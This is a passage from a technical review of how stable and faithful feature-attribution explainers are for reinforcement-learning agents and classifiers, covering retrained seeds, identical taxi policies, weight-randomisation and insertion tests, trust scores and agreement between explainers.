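Even agents that always take the same actions can have different attributions. Suppose an agent should act only when two on/off inputs are both 1. Agent A computes $3x_1 + 2x_2 - 4.5$ and acts if the result is positive. Agent B uses the same rule with $2x_1 + 3x_2 - 4.5$. They make the same choice in all four states, but ranking the inputs by gradient puts $x_1$ first for A and $x_2$ first for B, and both rankings are correct. If the explained output were the action itself (1 for acting, 0 for not acting), exact Shapley values over the four states would be the same for both agents.

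The difference between A and B matters once new states appear. If $x_1$ can rise to 2 while $x_2$ is 0, A acts and B doesn't.

Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement does not apply to agents A and B, because it covers only networks with equal outputs on every input. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) states the requirement more loosely, saying that two models should get the same explanation whenever they give the same output for the same input. This would be too strong if applied to one input at a time, because the functions $x_1$ and $x_2$ both return 1 at $(1,1)$ but depend on different variables.

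### Two causes of disagreement

When attributions differ between seeds, the explainer may be noisy, or the agents may depend on different features. Rerunning the explainer on each agent helps to separate these causes. If each agent gets $R$ independent explanations of the same state, then for any one feature

$$\text{variance of the agents' average scores} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{agent}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{R}$$

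Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 between reruns of the explainer, and the averages over ten reruns have a standard deviation of 0.10 between agents. Explainer noise then contributes $0.06^2/10 = 0.00036$ to the between-agent variance of 0.01, or less than 4%.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) followed this approach with classifiers in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, varying only the initial weights, and kept those with nearly the best accuracy. They first reran the explainers to find how many samples each network needed. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many as others, so a sample size that works for one agent may leave another's attributions noisy. They then compared networks using larger samples, on inputs where both predicted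 the same class, and still found large differences between the explanations in most cases.

Other work on supervised models also suggests that retraining changes attributions more than explainer noise does. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), importance scores varied far more across five model seeds than across five explainer seeds. In *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), a study of vehicle trajectory prediction, one model gave consistent results across five inference seeds, but models trained with different seeds disagreed almost as much as a random baseline about which surrounding vehicles helped the prediction. Support vector machines, whose training normally has a single best solution, did not have this problem in *Agree to Disagree* (2021), which makes them a useful control.

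The variance that remains after many reruns of the explainer doesn't prove that the agents depend on different features, because an explainer's error can be the same on every run but differ between agents. A plain gradient is zero wherever the output has flattened out, so it can miss a feature in one agent and find it in another. KernelSHAP queries impossible states, where agents that agree in every real state may give different outputs.

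Better evidence comes from an intervention, such as replacing the feature's value and checking which agents change their behaviour. For example, the Hopper agents that Engelhardt and colleagues trained differed in which inputs they needed.

### Eighty-two taxi policies with identical behaviour

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform a task about equally well. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) traces the term to the statistician Leo Breiman. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) uses a stricter definition for agents, in which policies trained on the same data must behave identically but differ internally, for example in their attributions.

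Gross and colleagues used a task in which a taxi has to complete five passenger jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 networks to copy those actions, each from a different seed. Passengers appear at random locations, so test runs can only estimate how similar two policies are. They instead used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach and the probability of every transition. It found that 82 policies behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups that failed at least some of the time.

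For each of the 82 policies, they combined gradients over all states in the dataset and ranked the ten inputs. The table shows the rankings for five policies.

| Input | Policies 5 and 15 | Policy 4 | Policy 1 | Policy 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Done | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Taxi x | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Taxi y | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Passenger on board | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Jobs done | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
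| Destination x | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Destination y | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Passenger location x | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Passenger location y | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

These differences are small as measured by Spearman's correlation. For policies 15 and 41, the squared rank differences add up to 12, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 12/990 \approx 0.93$. For policies 1 and 41, they add up to 22, so $\rho \approx 0.87$. The paper lists nine distinct rankings, and the average correlation between them is 0.94, with a minimum of 0.85. All nine have the same four inputs at the top and the same input in fifth place.

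Gross and colleagues count any difference in ranking as a Rashomon effect, so a swap of two neighbouring inputs is enough for policies 4 and 5 to qualify. However, they list only rankings shared by at least two policies, which covers 21 of the 82 policies, and the other 61 may differ more.

The differences must come from the networks rather than explainer noise, because a plain gradient involves no random draws and every policy was explained on the same states. But they may not involve anything that affects the taxi's behaviour. The inputs are whole numbers, and networks that choose the same action at each whole number can still have different slopes in between. The input "done" comes first in all nine rankings. If it marks the end of an episode, as its name suggests, it never changes while the taxi still has a decision to make.

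The conditional Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues compute for behaviour would have been the same for all 82 policies. These values depend only on the policy's actions in the states it visits and on how often it visits them, and neither differs among the 82. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that two policies may look the same under one measure of internal structure and different under another.

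### More jobs, different results

Gross and colleagues then took five of the policies and required more than five jobs. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

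With seven jobs, success ranges from 0 to 1 across policies that were indistinguishable on the original task. Gross and colleagues conclude that the policies' internal differences show up when the environment changes. But the experiment doesn't connect the differences in success to the attributions, because nobody used the attribution rankings to predict which policies would fail.

The published rankings give little sign that such a prediction would have worked. If the paper's two tables number the policies the same way, policies 4 and 5 have almost the same ranking ($\rho \approx 0.99$) but succeed at seven jobs with probabilities of 0.176 and 0.94, respectively. Policies 1 and 4 have less similar rankings ($\rho \approx 0.87$) but closer success rates, 0 and 0.176. Three policies are too few to settle the question. A proper test would use all 82 to check whether policies with similar rankings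 fail in similar ways.

The policies also learned by copying an expert, so they all had the same training data. This made it possible to isolate the effect of the seed. Agents trained by reward collect data that depends on their own actions, so they will probably differ more. The study shows that agents with identical behaviour can have different gradient rankings, but it can't show how often reward training produces such agents.

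### Four seeds of a vehicle-routing solver

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compares retrained networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, one stop at a time. Each network has an encoder, which reads the problem, and a decoder, which picks the next stop. The paper pairs each of three encoders, the attention-based ATT and the graph-based UNIMP and UNIMPMOE, with two decoders. The hard-mask decoder can choose only stops that satisfy every constraint, while the recourse decoder can break constraints during training but loses reward when it does.

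Afifi computed gradient attributions for four seeds of each combination and averaged the agreement over the six pairs of seeds. The stop columns compare individual locations. The last column compares which family of inputs received the most attribution: capacity and demand, geometry, time windows, or a group that includes the decoder's running state.

| Encoder and decoder | Top stop | Overlap of top three stops | Top family |
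| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATT, hard mask | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ATT, recourse | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| UNIMP, hard mask | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| UNIMP, recourse | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| UNIMPMOE, hard mask | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| UNIMPMOE, recourse | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The top stop matches between retrained networks about half the time. Chance agreement would be 2% if all 50 stops were equally likely, but it could be higher because some stops may attract attribution in every network. Afifi gives no chance level and doesn't specify whether the attributions being compared were for the same decision. Once two solvers pick different stops, their partial routes and remaining choices differ, which could explain why such different networks all score between 0.50 and 0.52. Feeding the same partial routes to all four seeds would rule out this explanation.

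Afifi's explanation is that many stops have similar attributions and that the best and second-best choices are close. The second part is doubtful, because the average gap between those choices in log-probability is 8.5 to 9.9, and a gap that size makes the chosen stop thousands of times as likely as the alternative. But a few very one-sided decisions could have raised the average.

Agreement on the top family depends on the explainer and is much higher for some combinations. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also agree on the top stop about half the time, while their agreement on the top family ranges from 0.63 to 0.85. For ATT, the gradient assigns about 60% of the attribution to capacity and demand, whereas Integrated Gradients assigns the largest share to time windows. The gradient's attribution is highly reproducible, but that doesn't make it correct.

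### Why coarser explanations reproduce better

Adding up scores within a group cancels some of the variation between seeds. If a group has $m$ features whose scores vary independently with the same mean and spread, the total's spread relative to its mean is $\sqrt m$ times smaller than a single score's. Even more of the variation can cancel when features are correlated. For example, one agent may give two correlated features scores of 0.5 and 0.1 while another gives them 0.1 and 0.5, but the total is 0.6 for both agents.

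Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such swaps can't be avoided in supervised models when equally good models rely on correlated features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, so no ranking can be faithful and stable unless it treats the features as tied. They propose averaging SHAP values over many retrained models, which produces near-ties for interchangeable features. The average is stable but no longer describes any single model.

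Grouping by object works in a similar way for agents that see images. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the attribution within each object, such as the ball or paddle in Pong, over a fixed set of frames. Because the frames are fixed, a change in the totals comes from the network's weights. In image classification, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that correlations based on the scores of image regions were stable across training seeds.

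A total does not show which member of the group the agent depends on. If a sensor fails, it matters a great deal whether the agent was using that sensor or a correlated one. Afifi's totals also use absolute values, so two agents can have the same top family even if its inputs push their decisions in opposite directions.

Some of the higher agreement is also due to chance, because there are fewer groups to choose from. If two unrelated explanations both name the same family at 75% of steps and a second family at the rest, they agree $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 \approx 63\%$ of the time, which equals the lowest value in Afifi's table. If both name the same family at 99% of steps, they agree 98% of the time, even if the remaining 1% never match. A high score can therefore mean that the explanation hardly changes from one decision to the next. Readers could calculate the agreement expected by chance if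 they knew how often each explanation names each family.

### Which part of training changes the attributions?

A training seed usually controls several random processes at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three of them in supervised classifiers: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying either one of these processes or all three within each pool. They measured the top-$k$ overlap between attributions for pairs of networks with similar accuracy, on inputs where both predicted the same class.

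On three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap between attributions, about as low as varying everything. Changing only the data order or dropout left the attributions more alike. The pattern was similar for all four explainers. On two image datasets, the differences between sources of randomness were much smaller. Apicella and colleagues used one type of network for tables and another for images, so they caution that they can't tell whether the data or the network is responsible.

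They are wrong to suggest, as one reason for the image result, that chance agreement is more likely on images because the top 10% contains hundreds of values instead of a handful. Two random selections of 10% share a tenth of their members on average, however many values there are.

It is unclear how far the result for initial weights applies to reward-trained agents. A classifier can start from new weights and still receive the same examples in the same order, but an agent with new weights takes different actions, reaches different states and so learns from different data. Its exploration and environment are usually random as well. Training the agent to copy an expert, as in the taxi study, or to learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes would separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data, but the study would then be of a different kind of training.

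### What retraining can show about an explainer

If one explainer's attributions vary less between seeds than another's on the same agents, the first explainer may be less noisy, or it may be worse at detecting real differences between the agents. The amount of variation between seeds therefore does not by itself show which explainer is better.

Retraining is more informative when researchers know how much the agents differ. For example, they can change an agent's weights without changing its function by doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. If the attributions then change by more than rounding and sampling error, a flaw in the attribution method caused the change.

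Retraining also shows how far an explanation generalises. One agent's attributions are weak evidence that a task requires attention to fuel, because an agent trained with another seed might manage with a different input. But attributions from other seeds, even if they all agree, don't explain why one deployed agent made a particular decision.

Comparisons between explainers may also change after retraining. For each of their classifiers, Müller and colleagues ranked pairs of explainers by how much the two disagreed. When they measured disagreement by the overlap of top features, the average correlation between the rankings from two networks was only 0.63 to 0.67. They left out correlations that weren't statistically significant, which probably raised the average. With Euclidean distance, the average correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. The training seed can therefore affect which explainers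 appear to agree, and the size of this effect depends on the disagreement measure.

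## Whether a stable attribution is a correct one

Neither retraining nor the other stability tests can show which of two explainers is right. An explainer that ignores the agent and returns identical scores for every state would get a perfect result on all of them. Some real explainers come close to this. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative signals as they pass back through the network, is an example from image classification. Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods whose maps change too little when random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

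### Randomising the weights

The parameter randomisation test checks for this failure. A researcher randomises the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and recomputes the attribution after each step. The agent loses what it learned, so its attributions should change a lot.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the randomisation test on four deep Q-networks, two that played well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that played badly (Pac-Man and Frostbite). They compared five methods that alter the input image and measure how the output changes: occlusion, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. For 1,000 states per game, they measured the similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation, using Spearman correlation, SSIM and a correlation of the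 edges in the two maps. They counted a map as unchanged if only its signs had flipped.

Most of the explainers passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges, but Huber and colleagues attributed this to LIME dividing the image into the same patches whatever the weights. The blurring method had a more serious problem, because its maps changed little when only the output layer was random. That layer turns the network's internal features into action-values, so a map that barely depends on it can't explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

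One attempted repair, covering each circle with black instead of blurring it, made almost no difference. The other, scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions together, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

Some algebra shows why the second repair works. Suppose that blurring a location changes the last hidden layer by $d$, and that the output layer multiplies by a matrix $W$. The original score is $\frac12\|Wd\|^2$. If $W$ has $m$ rows (one per action) of independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is

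$$\tfrac12\, m\,\sigma^2\, \|d\|^2$$

This ranks locations by how much they disturb the hidden layer, regardless of how the output layer uses the disturbance. For two locations with $d=(3,0)$ and $d=(0,1)$, nine actions and normally distributed weights, the original score ranks the first location higher in more than 99% of random draws. A signed score for one action does so in only half.

Passing the randomisation test proves little, however. When Huber and colleagues calibrated their similarity measures, pairs of random maps scored between 0.009 and 0.037 on average, so an explainer that drew a new random map every time would pass. It would fail a stability test, but an explainer that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and returned the resulting map for every state would pass both. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation test necessary but not sufficient.

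### Revealing the most important pixels first

Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test, like the one Zuo and colleagues used on Mario. They started from a frame with every pixel replaced, revealed the real pixels 84 at a time (about 1.2% of the frame), and recorded the network's output for the action it had chosen on the full frame. The score is the area under the curve of those outputs, and a higher score is better.

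The test used two outputs. The first was the action-value divided by its value on the full frame, which can stand in for the state-value because a deep Q-network takes the highest-valued action. The second was the advantage. Many of the advantage results are above zero, which can't happen if the best action's value is subtracted, so the value subtracted was presumably lower, such as the average over actions.

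They also filled the hidden pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. The table gives the results for Pac-Man. The last row is for random maps used in place of the explainer.

| Explainer | State-value, black fill | State-value, random fill | Advantage, black fill | Advantage, random fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
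| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (best of three versions) | 2.83 | 0.67 | 0.94 | −0.36 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black squares is the best explainer for the state-value when the test uses black fill, and worse than random maps when it uses random fill. Grey squares reverse the result. Black occlusion measures what happens when part of the frame turns black, and the black-fill test measures what happens when part of the frame stops being black, so the two measure nearly the same thing. With random fill, revealing a patch of empty background probably helps the network because it removes noise. Black occlusion gives that patch a score near zero, since covering black with black changes nothing.

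Huber and colleagues conclude that SARFA is best for the action-value, while occlusion and RISE suit the state-value. Under black fill, SARFA has the highest advantage score in three of the four games, and LIME has the highest in Breakout. The evidence for occlusion is weaker, since it leads on the state-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite but LIME leads in Breakout and Space Invaders. Under random fill, random maps score higher than all the original explainers on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

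The difference between SARFA and occlusion fits what SARFA was designed to do. The other explainers regularly highlighted the on-screen score, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. The score is very informative about how well the game is going, but perhaps of little use in choosing which way to move.

Small gaps in these results mean little. Occlusion averages 3.08 with a standard deviation of 3.2 across states, and LIME averages 2.83 with a standard deviation of 5.3. Treating the 1,000 states as independent gives standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.17, but the states come from a continuous stream of play, so the real uncertainty is larger. Occlusion's lead over random maps is probably real, but its lead over LIME could be due to chance.

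The choice of settings also affects the ranking. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on ten states and kept those that did best on the insertion test itself, within a limit of about three seconds per map. SARFA's best settings scored 7.03 on the tuning measure but took 12 seconds, so the study used settings that scored 1.46. A longer time limit may change the ranking.

Other fidelity tests avoid some of these problems. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the return that an Atari agent earns when it sees only the highlighted pixels. The return stayed at a comparable level with two methods that train a network to produce masks, one of them the paper's own, but fell considerably with gradient and perturbation methods. Measuring return over whole episodes accounts for inputs that rarely matter but are vital when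 they do, which SHAP importance missed in Engelhardt and colleagues' Hopper agent. But the hidden pixels must still be replaced with some value, and the agent may fail only because the resulting frames are unfamiliar.

A procedure called ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining without the highlighted features. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of compute. Another drawback for agents is that a new agent may manage without an input that the original one depended on, as with the retrained Hopper agents.

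### Changing the game instead of the picture

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested saliency maps by changing the game's state. It used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can move objects or edit the score before the game draws the next frame. The resulting frames follow the game's drawing rules, unlike frames with grey squares or blurred patches.

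Atrey and colleagues had first surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any experimental support. Some were unfalsifiable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend that a claim name the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should follow.

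They then tested three claims of this kind on two agents, one for Breakout and one for the maze game Amidar. They computed gradient, blurring and object-masking maps for each.

| Claim | Change to the game | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels through the bricks | Move the tunnel sideways, with and without the ball and paddle | Saliency did not follow the tunnel consistently |
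| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Fix, randomise, reset or count down the score | Reward fell by varying amounts, saliency stayed similar |
| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | Distance had almost no effect on saliency |

The score experiment is the most relevant to stability. Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play. Under all four edits, saliency on the score stayed close to its original pattern over time, even though the agent often died earlier. The correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the four values was statistically significant. A stability test that treated the score as irrelevant would have rated these maps highly.

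The saliency maps were right in one respect, because editing the score did hurt the agent's play, but they didn't show which edits would do the most harm. Similarly, the Breakout agent may have learned to respond to tunnels in some places and not in others. If so, the uneven saliency is accurate and the general claim about tunnels is wrong.

For the third claim, Atrey and colleagues also looked at 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, although two of the five enemies had statistically significant correlations, in opposite directions. When they moved the enemies, the result was clearer, with all five correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 and none significant.

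The study used one agent per game, so it can't show how often such claims are wrong. The procedure should also work in any simulator that lets researchers set the state.

### Agents with a known answer

The most direct test of correctness uses an agent whose dependence on its inputs is known in advance. A researcher can create such an agent by writing its policy by hand. Suppose a lander fires its main engine whenever $-2v_y - y > 0$, where $y$ is its height and $v_y$ its vertical velocity. The rule doesn't use the other six inputs, so the gradient of the left-hand side should be −1 for height, −2 for velocity and zero for everything else. The researcher has to compute attributions for this sum rather than for the yes-or-no decision, because the decision's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

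Even here, the correct scores depend on the explainer. KernelSHAP should give the leg flags scores of zero, while conditional Shapley values should give them nonzero scores, because a leg on the ground is a sign that the craft is low. A fair test would use a separate set of correct scores for each explainer.

The other way is to add irrelevant inputs, such as random numbers, to the agent's state. Training may leave small weights on these inputs, in which case the agent does respond to them and a non-zero score is correct. Setting their first-layer weights to zero after training ensures that the correct score is zero.

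In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained image classifiers for which some features were known to matter more than others, and found that some explainers were more likely than others to exaggerate the importance of the wrong features. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar test for text. Researchers plant a telltale word in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explainer ranks it near the top.

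No published study appears to compare several explainers on agents of this kind, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. Some work comes close. Beechey and Şimşek compared their estimates with exact Shapley values, which tests the approximation but not whether Shapley values are the right explanation. According to Huber and colleagues, Greydanus and colleagues tested whether people could use saliency maps to identify overfit policies. The experimenters knew which policies had overfitted, but the result also depended on how people read the maps.

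Readable policies could provide the missing test of whether an attribution is correct. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method for producing small decision trees that play Atari games and control simulated robots. Its 16-node program for Pong relies mainly on the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball, so an attribution method that highlighted anything else would be wrong about that program. Gradient-based methods would not be useful on it, though, because a tree's output changes only in steps.

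The same paper shows that the rules of a game don't reliably show which features matter to an agent. The object of Seaquest is to save divers, but divers were not among the most important features. Both the tree and the network it imitated spent their time fighting sharks, which also earned reward. A researcher who expected the explanation to highlight divers would have judged a correct explanation wrong. Huber and colleagues make this objection to a chess test by Puri and colleagues, which compared saliency maps with the pieces that human experts had marked as important.

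### More smoothing, more stability

An explainer can also become more stable because it has lost information. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, introduced a method with a setting that controls this directly. Like Integrated Gradients, it moves from a baseline to the input in small steps. At each step $k$ it divides the change in output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, among the features:

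$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\big((g_i^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j^{(k)})^2/\tau\big)}$$

Here $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at that step, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. At a very high temperature, every feature gets an equal share regardless of what the network does with it.

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, shows the effect. The table uses a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. Its last column gives the local Lipschitz ratio, where lower is more stable.

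| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Lipschitz ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Regularised, $\tau = 3$ | 2.86 | 0.14 | 2.86 |
| Regularised, $\tau = 30$ | 1.72 | 1.28 | 2.14 |
| Regularised, $\tau = 300$ | 1.52 | 1.48 | 2.12 |

Each increase in temperature improves stability but gives more of the credit to an input that has no effect. With two features, the ratio can fall by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$. With $N$ features, an even split lowers it by a factor of $\sqrt N$, which is nearly 400 for a colour image with 150,000 values.

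Myana and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not agents. On six networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, its max-sensitivity was 31 to 200 times lower than the next-best method's. Its RIS, which they computed from the lengths of whole vectors instead of feature by feature, was only 1.4 to 13 times lower. That version of RIS divides by the size of the attribution, so the larger gains on max-sensitivity probably come partly from spreading small scores over many features. The method's average lead in fidelity was only 0.44%.

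Myana and colleagues also varied the temperature. Fidelity peaked at around 3, and so did localisation, which measures how well the highlighted pixels match the outline of the object. Above 3, stability levelled off and their measure of noise in the maps kept improving, but fidelity and localisation fell. Choosing the temperature by noise alone would therefore set it too high. They warn that stability and low noise don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

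The recommended temperature won't transfer to agents without adjustment. Multiplying all of an agent's action-values by 10 multiplies the squared gradients by 100, so a temperature of 3 has the effect that 0.03 had before.

Smoothing doesn't always reduce fidelity. Yeh and colleagues measured how well an attribution predicts the change in output when the input is perturbed. Sarpong and Commey cite Yeh and colleagues' proof that, under certain conditions, smoothing lowers max-sensitivity without making these predictions worse. The test averages over a neighbourhood of perturbations, and a smoothed attribution also describes a neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey see the real conflict as between fidelity at a single point and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. The average may be more useful for an agent with noisy sensors.

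### Adding stability and fidelity together

Since neither property is enough, some researchers combine them into one number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a trust score:

$$T = \alpha R + (1-\alpha) F, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

$R$ is stability under small random changes to the input, and $F$ is fidelity. An explainer that returns constant scores has $R=1$, so its equally weighted average of $R$ and $F$ is 0.5 even if its fidelity is zero. Another explainer scores higher than 0.5 only if its fidelity exceeds its instability ($F > 1-R$).

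The paper's fidelity formula makes matters worse. It hides the top $k$ features by replacing them with their averages and computes

$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the input without those features and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The overall fidelity is the average over several values of $k$. Ralinirina and colleagues write that a value near 1 means that hiding the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. The formula gives the opposite, because the value is 1 when the prediction doesn't move at all. Their results follow the formula: fidelity mostly falls as they hide more features, when the version they describe should rise.

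One study tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. Hiding LIME's top three features changed the neural network's prediction by 1.6% on average, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's top three. LIME still gets the better trust score. The table shows the score recalculated with fidelity reversed to match the paper's description.

| Explainer | Stability | Fidelity, as printed | Trust score | Fidelity, reversed | Trust score |
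| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.236 | 0.465 |
| LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.115 | 0.427 |
| Constant scores on unused features | 1 | up to 1 | up to 1 | 0 or more | 0.5 or more |

Reversing the formula puts SHAP ahead of LIME, but the constant explainer scores higher than both. The original formula is no better, since a constant explainer that always selects features the model ignores could score close to 1, compared with the paper's highest score of 0.871.

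The most stable combination in the experiment, at 0.978, was SHAP on an XGBoost model, where SHAP returned all zeros for some inputs. To avoid dividing by zero, Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to every score. This gives every feature in an all-zero explanation the same score, so any two such explanations count as identical. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are uninformative, but their stability still raises the trust score.

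Multiplying the stability and fidelity scores would help, because an explainer with no fidelity would then get zero. It is safer to set a minimum for fidelity, discard the explainers below it, and compare the stability of the rest. This still requires a fidelity test that works, and for agents the result of that test may depend on the values used to replace masked inputs.

### Agreement between explainers

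When people can't test whether an explanation is correct, they often run several explainers and trust the results on which the explainers agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. The researchers developed six measures of agreement from these interviews. Suppose one explainer gives a lander's vertical velocity, height and tilt scores of −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, another gives them −0.4, −0.6 and +0.1, and both give all other inputs a score of zero.

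| Measure | What it counts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same rank and sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features | 0.5 |
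| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

The same two explanations can agree completely under one measure and not at all under another, so a study that reports "agreement" has to specify which measure it used.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explainers on tabular, text and image classifiers. On one dataset of criminal-justice records, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

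This pattern follows from the formulas. For $f = 5x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(0.1, 2)$, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give $(5,1)$, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and gradient-times-input both give $(0.5, 2)$. The first pair ranks $x_1$ higher and the second ranks $x_2$ higher, yet all four are correct. A majority vote among explainers would therefore depend on how many of each type it included.

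Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between explainers is informative about the model only to the extent that the explainers share the same definition of a missing feature, baseline, path and perturbations. Otherwise, the explainers measure different things, and we should expect their results to differ. This is a good reason not to treat disagreement as an error, but it also weakens the evidence from agreement, because explainers that share all of these choices will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if an agent behaves oddly on impossible states, every explainer that queries it on those states can be wrong in the same way.

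An accurate explanation of one state can differ from the overall ranking of features. For example, a leg touching the ground matters a great deal at landing and not at all for the rest of the flight. This raises a related problem for one use of agreement in reinforcement learning. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes work by Russell and Santos, who fitted decision trees to a reward function and compared the features that mattered in individual states with those that mattered overall. They argued that a good match between the two rankings is a reason to trust them.

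People rarely have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Agreement is most useful for checking a calculation. With a fixed background, KernelSHAP run on all 254 coalitions of the lander's inputs should match Shapley values computed directly from the definition. If it doesn't, at least one of the two programs has a bug.

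## Testing the stability measures themselves

A correctly implemented stability measure can still mislead, because its formula may give high scores to the wrong thing. Metric validation checks for this by running the measure on cases whose correct scores are known, before anyone uses it to rank explainers.

### A decision tree and pure noise

*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity on one case that should get a perfect score and one that should get the worst.

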